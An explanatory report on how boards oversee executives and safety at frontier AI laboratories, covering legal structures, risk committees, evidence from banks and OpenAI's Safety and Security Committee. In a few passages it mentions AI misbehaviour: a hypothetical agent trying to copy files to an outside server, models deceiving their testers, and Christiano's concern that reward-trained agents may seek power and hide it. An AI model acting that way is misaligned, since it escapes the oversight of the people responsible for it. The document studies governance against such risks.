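# Board oversight of executives and safety at frontier AI laboratories

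## What a board does and who controls the AI laboratories

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading ones outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Each has a board of directors or belongs to a parent company that has one (Google DeepMind answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent). A board is a small group, often around ten people, with legal authority over the company. It appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can usually remove them.

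Banks, airlines and food manufacturers have boards too, but the directors of an AI laboratory may have to answer for different things. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and it was also heading for a stock market value of about $1.5 trillion. The same few directors are responsible for both the technology's effects and the company's value. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the subject seemed obscure until November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later.

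### What directors do

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board either manages a company's business itself or directs the people who manage it. Boards of large companies nearly always do the latter, because their members tend to have other jobs. For example, Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, runs the drug company Novartis.

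The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes principles of corporate governance that describe a board's job. Directors choose the chief executive, replace them when necessary and plan for a successor. They approve the strategy, the annual budget and major purchases, which at an AI laboratory means data centres and the chips inside them. They decide how much risk the company will accept, and what kinds. They also watch for conflicts of interest and make sure employees can report wrongdoing without fear of reprisal.

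Boards also use pay to show a chief executive what they care about. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk 1 billion restricted shares. He keeps them only if the company reaches a series of market values and founds a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering. A further award, in March, depends on market value and on data centres in space. Neither award has a condition about the safety of AI models.

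Between major decisions, much of a board's work is asking questions. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, tells directors that they need to read only what is material to the decision before them, but that they must read it critically, even when it comes from management. That standard is reasonable for a budget but harder to meet for test results on a model that hardly anyone outside the company has used.

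Boards divide this work among committees. An audit committee deals with the accounts, a compensation committee with pay, and a nominating committee with future directors, and some companies add a risk committee. A committee can spend much longer on a subject than the full board would, and it can call in staff whom the full board would never meet. The OECD recommends that internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own controls, have direct access to the board, so that they can report problems without going through the executives involved.

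All of this is oversight, which is different from management. SpaceX divides the two in the conventional way. Its directors concentrate on the most serious risks and the processes for handling them, while executives assess the risks and run the controls. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Managers design the tests, hire the biologists and decide how many weeks to spend. A director asks whether the tests would catch the danger if it were there, and who would tell the board. She would be doing little oversight if she saw only a slide marking the tests as passed, but if she started rewriting the tests she would become a manager, and nobody would be left to check her work.

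### Whom directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. For example, a director may not push the company into an unfair deal from which she profits. In an ordinary corporation, directors serve the company and its shareholders. As Anthropic noted when it described its own structure, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a director who wants to keep her seat has reason to put shareholders' financial interests first.

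A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code, must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its founding certificate. Anthropic's board, for example, may weigh harm to the public against lost revenue when deciding whether to deploy a model. Under the same statute, however, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A member of the public who thinks the board struck the balance badly has no vote and, on that ground alone, no legal claim. Anthropic has acknowledged that the form permits directors to look beyond shareholders but does not make them accountable to anyone else. The form is also largely untried. Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these directors' duties only in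 July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

An independent director is one with no job at the company and no tie judged likely to bias decisions. Donald Harrison, a Google executive, counted as independent on SpaceX's board until he resigned in November 2026, although, as the Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* notes, Google and SpaceX sell rival AI models. SpaceX reviewed his relationships with the company, including payments between it and his employer, and found them small enough under stock exchange rules. He also held one of the seats filled by holders of Musk's own class of shares. Independence in this sense mostly concerns employment and financial ties to the company, so an independent director may still be close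 to the person in charge and may not understand the technology.

The OECD considers it good practice for different people to serve as chair and chief executive. OpenAI follows this practice, with Bret Taylor as chair. Anthropic does so formally. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Daniela Amodei as chair, but she is also the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At SpaceX, Musk holds both posts.

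### Electing directors, removing the chief executive, stopping a release

Control of an AI laboratory includes at least three powers: electing directors, removing the chief executive, and stopping the release of a model. A different group of people can hold each one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, drawing on the company's prospectus, explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because that decision belongs to the board. The power to elect directors works well over years but badly when a decision is needed within days. If the trustees learned three days before a launch that the company planned to release a model they thought dangerous, they could call the directors, or replace some of them and hope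 the new ones acted in time.

Directors use their own judgement and do not take instructions from whoever elected them. The OECD warns boards against acting as an assembly of representatives from different constituencies. A trustee may therefore elect a cautious director who becomes less cautious once she has seen the company's accounts.

OpenAI separates the powers differently. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model release without firing anyone. On paper, this is the most direct of the three powers and the easiest to use on short notice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right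 of approval over the company's actions. The doubt is reasonable, because the power to halt releases does little if committee members hear about releases late or never expect to use it.

SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk, though the power to remove executives usually defines a board. Under the company's charter, only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove him from the board and from his leadership positions, and he is the dominant holder of that class. The directors can advise him, outvote him on a resolution, or resign.

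### One release, from the test team to the board

A release decision starts long before a company has a model to release, with a safety framework. This is the company's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards before development or release continues. Anthropic, for example, maintains one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and a separate voluntary one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which can go further than the law. The later steps vary by company. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the steps it follows, using its o1 model as an example, and the account below is based on that description.

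The Safety and Security Committee approves the framework, including the criteria for a successful launch. This is a director's first chance to intervene and probably the easiest, because no product has a launch date yet and no sales team is waiting. To use it, she would need to know which test result would actually make the company hold a model back, and who can change that threshold later.

Staff then measure what the model can do in dangerous areas, and outside specialists attack it to see whether its safeguards hold, a practice known as red teaming. Directors are not present for this testing, nor should they be. They mostly need the details that a summary leaves out, such as whether the testers ran out of time, whether they tested the version that customers will get or an earlier one, and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion.

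The results go to the executives, who read them alongside the launch calendar and news about competitors and decide whether to propose a release. The people who condense hundreds of pages into a briefing generally want to launch. A director can intervene by hearing from the safety staff without their managers present. OpenAI promised its committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which could mean private meetings of this kind or a quarterly presentation.

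OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay the launch until its concerns are addressed. For o1, the committee reviewed both the criteria OpenAI had used to judge the model fit for launch and the results. It was right to review both, because a model can pass a test that is too easy. OpenAI says the briefings cover "major" releases. If executives decide which releases are major, they also decide when the committee can use its power.

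After the launch, the committee receives reports on how the model behaves in use. A director can then press for new restrictions, but the announcement mentions only a power to delay a release, not one to withdraw a model already on sale.

OpenAI's 2024 description is about launches, so it leaves out internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before or without public release. For example, engineers might set an unreleased model to write the code that will train its successor. Some of the dangers that worry safety researchers, such as a model acting outside the limits its developer set, can arise from internal use alone. The committee's formal mandate is wider. Not For Private Gain quotes text that covers safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which is arguably broad enough to include internal use. To oversee that use,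 a director would have to know which unreleased models the staff are already running and what those models have permission to access, and there is no launch date to prompt anyone to tell her.

### Who controls the five companies

The arrangements at the main laboratories looked like this in late 2026.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects most directors | Board body that handles safety |
|---|---|---|---|
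| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders, with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding about half the votes | Audit committee, as part of general risk |
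| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through high-vote shares | Audit committee, as part of general risk |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary for-profit corporation, in Texas | Holders of Class B shares, chiefly Musk | None specific to AI; the full board and its committees oversee risk |

Three of the five companies have dual-class shares, which give some owners more votes per share than others. The Next Web (2026) says this design is common among large American technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, but that SpaceX's version is more extreme than most. Each Class B share at SpaceX carries ten votes, and Class B holders together elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which is five of the eight seats in the June 2026 prospectus. The prospectus provided for an audit committee and a combined compensation and nominating committee, and allowed the board to create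 others.

A trust and the seven co-founders share control of Anthropic. The trust chooses most of the directors, but the co-founders, through a company they own, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

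The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company overlap heavily, and recent appointees have come from both finance and AI safety. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He attends meetings of the operating company's board without a vote. Christiano had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so laboratories evidently don't consider many people qualified for this work.

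These differences may not change what the companies do. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal forms and similar promises to benefit humanity.

### The positions in dispute

There are four views on who should hold the power. Some people would give it to experienced directors who follow ordinary board practice, as at banks or drug companies. Others would give the final say to a body with no financial stake, like Anthropic's trust, or at least to a nonprofit bound to a public mission, like OpenAI's foundation. The foundation does have a financial stake, which OpenAI put at 26% of the operating company's equity when the 2025 restructuring closed. A third group favors founder control because they trust the people who built the company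 to resist investors' demands for quick returns. A fourth group thinks the responsibility is too large for any company board and must fall to authorities outside the company.

The disagreement depends largely on five questions of fact and law: whether directors learn what happens inside the laboratory; whether their decisions stand when executives, staff and investors oppose them; what the law requires of directors after a safety failure; whether directors with other jobs can keep up with the technology; and whether the trouble so far comes from the high stakes or from the inexperience of the people involved.

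## The case for experienced directors and ordinary board practice

Supporters of ordinary board practice argue that the laboratories are young and that their internal controls have not kept up with their growth. One went from a research group to one of the world's most valuable companies within a few years. They see this as a familiar problem, because banks, airlines and nuclear plants also manage hazards that their directors cannot inspect in person, and over decades they worked out who must report what to whom. People who have spent their careers working under such arrangements could set them up at a laboratory.

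Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has set out much of this case. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he observed that the laboratories had invented elaborate structures, such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's trust, but seemed from public information to lack a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up board committees for safety. Schuett advised copying what already works elsewhere before inventing anything more, although he said this might not be enough.

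The view does not require every director to understand how a model works. A former bank director may be unable to judge a test of a model's biological knowledge, but she has probably watched a manager explain away a bad number, and she knows which documents to ask for next.

### The standard tools

A board risk committee, made up mostly of independent directors, focuses on how much risk the company is taking. Without one, the audit committee has to divide its time between risk and the accounts.

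The committee needs someone inside the company whose job is to inform it. A chief risk officer, the executive who tracks risks across the whole business, can do this. She usually works with the chief executive day to day but also reports to the committee, and reporting to the committee matters most when the two executives disagree. A chief executive who wants to meet a launch date can pressure a subordinate, but he has less leverage if only the committee can dismiss her or cut her pay.

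The board also writes down its risk tolerance, which is how much and what kind of harm the company will accept. The statement has to be specific enough that a test result could contradict it, unlike "We take safety seriously." It also needs triggers, which are measurements that require a named person to act by a deadline. The laboratories' safety frameworks already contain thresholds of this sort. Ordinary board practice would add that only the board can change a threshold, and that directors are automatically notified when one is crossed, whether or not management thinks the result is important.

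Most large companies divide the daily work of managing risk according to the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are also responsible for the risks it creates. At a laboratory, these would be the leaders of research projects and, above them, an executive such as the chief scientist. The second line is a separate risk and compliance team that supplies expertise the builders lack and challenges their conclusions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

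Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how this would work at an AI company. He advised against splitting final responsibility for risk between two executives, because sharing it tends to dilute it. He also doubted that a laboratory should give the challenger's role to its existing safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A safety team that builds a safeguard would also be reviewing its own work.

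Schuett reports several criticisms of the model. Risk teams may be too close to the people making the money, or lack the skill to contradict them. They may also see only what the builders choose to show them. Sharing responsibility among several groups can mean that no one takes it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, though it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

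An internal audit team is permanent and independent of management. Its head tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how dangerous a model is. In his paper on internal audit, Schuett gives several reasons why a laboratory's board might need this second opinion. Nobody may have tested for a particular capability. Results from a controlled test may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the world. The people running the tests often built the model and want to ship it. Tests of outward behaviour would also be unreliable if the model could deceive its testers.

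*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what an internal audit team could examine first. Auditing the model itself, for instance by checking its dangerous-capability tests, gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, and the findings go out of date as people discover new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as the access controls on an unreleased model, is cheaper, and the findings stay current for longer. Auditing governance, for instance by checking whether anyone overrode a hold on a release, is cheaper still. The usual annual audit cycle would be slow for a laboratory. The paper cites a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, so three new models could appear between audits.

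The same paper describes advantages of having a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists, including the company's control over who sees its most sensitive material. Some laboratories already have a reason to build such a team. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking their risk management, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The companies can choose who does the checking.

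Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. He adds that few people know both auditing and AI, so a laboratory would have to train them. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

Incident reporting gives the board information that no scheduled test would produce. A good system covers near misses as well as accidents. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy files to an outside server and fails only because a password has expired. A written account of who noticed, when, and what should change is still worth having. Directors should hear about serious cases at once and see the trend in the rest. A quarter with no reports should worry them, since it more likely means that staff have stopped reporting than that nothing went wrong. Schuett suggests that internal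 audit could also receive complaints from employees who fear their managers, such as an engineer whose research lead wants to release a model despite signs of dangerous behaviour.

The remaining tools apply to the chief executive personally. Independent directors evaluate the chief executive each year, and at a laboratory the evaluation could include whether the directors received bad news promptly and in full. They would need to ask both the chief executive and the safety staff about this.

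A board can attach a safety condition to executive pay, though Musk's awards at SpaceX have none. But if a bonus depends on a low number of incidents, managers have a reason not to record them. It is safer to hold back part of the bonus for several years and cancel it if the executive turns out to have concealed something or skipped a required test.

Conflict-of-interest rules require executives to disclose outside investments and to stay out of decisions that affect those investments. A chief executive who owns part of a chip company, for example, should not negotiate the laboratory's contract with it. Finally, a succession plan names someone who could take over immediately and someone who could take over in two years. Without such a plan, the chief executive will know that the board would find it hard to dismiss them because it has no replacement ready.

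### When a test result crosses a trigger

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI laboratory plans to launch a model on day 22. Its board requires the risk committee to approve the safeguards before the company releases any model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A model triggers this rule if it reaches 50% on a test of 200 questions about how to troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments.

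On day 1 the model answers 108 questions (54%) correctly. The research lead owns this risk so, without having to decide whether the result is alarming, she halts launch preparations, limits access to the forty people who need the model for their work and tells the chief risk officer.

On day 2 the risk officer sends the chair of the risk committee a one-page note, with a copy to the chief executive. It contains the score, the trigger, the steps taken and a list of what nobody knows yet. A note sent this early may turn out to be a false alarm, but waiting for certainty would let management choose when the board finds out.

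On day 4 the research team discovers that 30 of the questions leaked into the model's training data and that the model got 27 of them right. Without those questions, the model scores 81 out of 170, just under 48%. The team asks to resume the launch. The request is honest, since leaked questions do inflate scores.

The risk team is not satisfied, so it reruns the other 170 questions, giving the model several attempts and a search tool, as a determined user would. The score rises to 56%. Internal audit reviews how the company handled past leaks, taking no position on the biology. It finds that the research team left leaked questions in when it tested the two previous models, both of which passed. It also finds that the company chose the 50% trigger with the full set of questions in mind. On day 8 the head of audit sends these findings directly to the committee.

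The committee meets on day 10 and hears from the research lead, the risk officer and the head of audit, partly without the chief executive present. It keeps the hold in place and pays outside biologists to write 60 new questions. On day 18 the model answers 33 of them (55%) correctly. The committee agrees to a launch with stronger filters, provided that outside testers cannot get past them, and the model goes on sale on day 36, two weeks late. At its next meeting the full board receives a written account and adopts a rule on leaked questions.

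At a company without these arrangements, the matter could easily end on day 4. The research team corrects the score to 48%, the launch goes ahead, and some weeks later, without anyone having lied to them, the directors read that the model passed its biology test.

### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the closest thing to a test of these tools, because they publish a good deal about how they organise risk management and the crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit them all at once.

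Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six measures, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was one of its five best-paid executives, and whether the board's risk committee met more often than average.

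They then compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% lower when they compared banks with one another, and 13.2% lower when they followed the same bank over time. The average fall on those days would therefore be about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%, a worthwhile but modest improvement. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

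A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, in which case the bank's caution, rather than the officer, explains the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations. They predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after 1998, since those changes should not directly affect its own losses. Higher scores were still linked to lower tail risk, but they think both explanations are partly true.

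They also found that the share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008. Creating the post was clearly not enough to prevent a crisis. Another finding was that the banks that lost most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls afterwards any more than other banks did. A laboratory that plans to fix its governance after the first serious accident may likewise not do so.

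The other study concerns whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, gathered 2006 data on 372 American banks, including reporting lines for 85 of them. They measured shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when shareholders in the average bank among the 85 lost 26%. Allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

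These huge differences come from very few banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of either result. Aebi and colleagues also could not rule out that some unmeasured quality made a bank both safer and more inclined to give its risk officer access to directors.

Their result on risk committees gives less support to ordinary practice. Having a separate committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting it held in 2006 with returns about 5 points higher. By those estimates, a committee had to meet seven times a year to be associated with higher returns than having no committee, but the average committee met four times. A committee that rarely meets may be worse than none if the other directors assume it is handling risk.

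After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required larger banks to have a risk committee and a risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the possibility that some banks would treat the requirement as a nuisance and comply only in form. The same could happen at a laboratory that appoints a risk officer mainly to reassure investors.

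### Hazards without a loss record

A bank can use decades of default records and daily prices to set its limits. In the invented case above, nobody could have said how many deaths a score of 50% implied, or whether the trigger should have been 30%. Schuett lists the lack of precedent for many AI risks among the main difficulties of governing AI, because companies must rely on forecasts, which are less reliable than estimates based on past losses. An experienced director can insist that a threshold exists and that nobody moves it quietly, but she can't know from experience where it should be.

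The banking studies also measured harm to shareholders, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the laboratory. A risk officer could protect the share price and still approve a release that leaves the public worse off, unless the board's written risk tolerance counts harm to outsiders.

The tools' benefits for information flow probably do carry over. A direct line from the risk officer to the board stops a chief executive from filtering bad news, even without data on past losses. Auditors who can open any file also help without such data, as do reports of near misses, which give a laboratory some record to learn from before a catastrophe. These are good reasons to adopt the tools even though the evidence for them comes from a different kind of risk.

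Aebi and colleagues warn that a stronger risk function could lower a bank's profits outside a crisis. A bank can perhaps accept that, but for a laboratory racing its competitors, the harm from a two-week delay would be immediate, while the benefit might never become visible.

### OpenAI's board since 2024

OpenAI's choice of directors has come closest to putting this view into practice. After Altman's return in November 2023, Bret Taylor led a small board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI added Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had led nonprofits and sat on Pfizer's board. The company presented the three new directors, none of whom was an AI researcher, as people who had led global organisations and dealt with complex regulation.

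OpenAI added technical expertise to its board later, appointing Zico Kolter in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. He now chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that Christiano had advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he has also seen the laboratories from the government's side.

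Most of the other recruits have come from business and finance. Adebayo Ogunlesi of the investment company BlackRock held at least four other directorships when he joined, according to All Global News' *OpenAI appoints BlackRock exec to its board*. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July 2026. Vélez built a digital bank with more than 135 million customers in a heavily regulated industry. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where he was at one point chief risk officer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. That experience should help him notice if a company's risk officer has no access to its board.

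The two men also suit a company preparing to go public. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads their appointments as a sign of a coming listing, possibly in 2027. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business publication, reports that OpenAI wanted executives who had run large listed companies as it strengthened its governance for the offering. That motive does not make them worse overseers of safety, since a listed company needs working controls and honest reports to its board. But investors will press hardest about risks to the company, and directors chosen with investors in mind may do the same. Aebi and colleagues found no benefit during the crisis from having more directors with a finance background, though they studied banks.

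A more specific objection is that Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers, which the OpenAI Foundation did not mention when it announced the appointments. The payments may well be small for companies of that size, and a bank has its own reasons to want a supplier whose models are reliable and secure. Still, each man runs a business that gains from getting better models sooner and at a lower price. The usual remedy is for a director to leave the room when the board discusses his company's contract. That works for contracts but is harder to apply to a vote on delaying a release, because a delay affects every customer, and a director who stepped aside from all such votes would miss the decisions that matter most for safety.

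## The case for control without a financial stake: OpenAI's foundation

People who want a body with no financial stake to have the final say worry about what directors stand to gain. They argue that even a very experienced director will find it hard to vote for a delay if the people who elected her, or her own business, would lose money.

The argument starts from the claim that safety decisions can cost investors money. Delaying a launch postpones revenue and gives competitors time to reach the same customers. Safeguards can also be expensive after launch. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president who oversees safety work, said the extra protections on one new model might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, although some safety measures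 also help sales, such as those that stop a model from leaking customers' data.

The second premise is that directors who answer to investors will give too little weight to harm that falls on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $800 billion could earn an extra $2 billion from a release, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. The investors' expected loss is $0.8 billion, so they would favor the release. The expected loss to outsiders is $5 billion, far more than the release would earn. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 100, the investors would expect to lose $8 billion and would oppose the release too. The premise therefore matters most when the expected gain from a release exceeds the investors' expected loss but not the public's.

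From these premises, supporters conclude that people who gain nothing from a release should make the final decision about it. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a director with no financial reason to be reckless may also have little reason to spend her weekends reading test results. She might even be too cautious, since she loses nothing if a useful medical model arrives a year late. Supporters would answer that a legal duty to a public mission can motivate her instead.

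The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of the company it controls, so OpenAI is not a pure case of control without a financial stake. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025 and at roughly $190 billion to $220 billion after a funding round in March 2026. That money pays for charity, including a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to what OpenAI calls AI resilience, so a Foundation director could honestly believe that a profitable launch will save lives. OpenAI's arrangement therefore depends mostly on rules about what directors may consider.

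### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI first proposed a different structure, in December 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, an ordinary public benefit corporation would have run the business, and a separate nonprofit would have done philanthropy with no explicit role in AI safety.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began her review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next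 day that it would not object to the restructuring.

The Foundation can appoint and remove the operating company's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or give other shares a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, but it must notify California 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in the shares' rights.

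Under the most unusual term, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, instead of doing the balancing normally expected of a public benefit corporation's board. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In the invented example, the directors would no longer consider the investors' $2 billion, but they would still consider the model's benefits to its users.

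A determined director could probably find a way around this rule. She could argue that delay deprives humanity of a useful tool, or that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. She would be treating money as a means to the mission, and it isn't clear that the rule forbids that.

The wording of the mission matters more when the mission is the only test. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and had eventually removed every reference to safety. The 2023 version described AI that "safely benefits humanity", according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. The deletion is a bad sign, but it may have little legal effect because the agreement with the California Attorney General takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change.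 The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

The structure relies on the Safety and Security Committee for decisions about individual models. The company had to promise the committee by contract an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The committee can require protective measures or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. For example, if the company's limit on a biology test were 50% and a model scored 48%, the committee could still halt the release.

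The committee's chair cannot be a director of the operating company but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, models and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

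### From Altman's seat to Christiano's

The committee was much less independent at first. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, while former employees were criticising the company, as Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reports. Its members were Sam Altman, three other directors and five senior technical staff, so six of the nine worked for the company whose safeguards they were reviewing. They could only make recommendations to the full board, and the first were due after 90 days. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Altman was still a member when Zico Kolter joined in August.

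As a result of the committee's review, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, with authority to delay launches. Altman and the technical staff left the committee. Kolter became chair, with Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as the other members.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). But the agreements made that authority harder to remove. OpenAI had granted it voluntarily and could have withdrawn it quietly, but the Foundation must now notify California before making any material change to it.

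Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee on 9 September 2026. He remains an adviser to the US government, and the OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all evaluations of models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he had come to see a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these figures are personal beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

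He worries in particular that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, so that each improvement would produce better researchers to make the next one. He thinks this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he worries that this might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If progress suddenly accelerated, developers would have less time to fix this problem and more to lose if they failed.

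Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it chose to. He describes his decision as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asks the public to judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. This standard is sensible but hard to apply to the committee he joined, which works mostly in private.

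### Two formal delays and the Astra launch

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's move towards profit. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information or data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back, according to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain.

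This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. It comes from the person best placed to know, but he also has an interest in showing that his committee works. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but pointed out that the public still does not know when or why the committee used its powers. A two-day delay for a missing test would mean much less than a two-month delay over an unsolved danger. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may not yet have asked them to give up much.

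The informal delays may be more encouraging. If managers expect the committee to ask for certain data, they have a reason to collect it before the review, so the committee influences the testing without having to vote.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a much more dangerous model. On 1 September the company announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That level is for the most serious capabilities, and no model had reached it before. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that this required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

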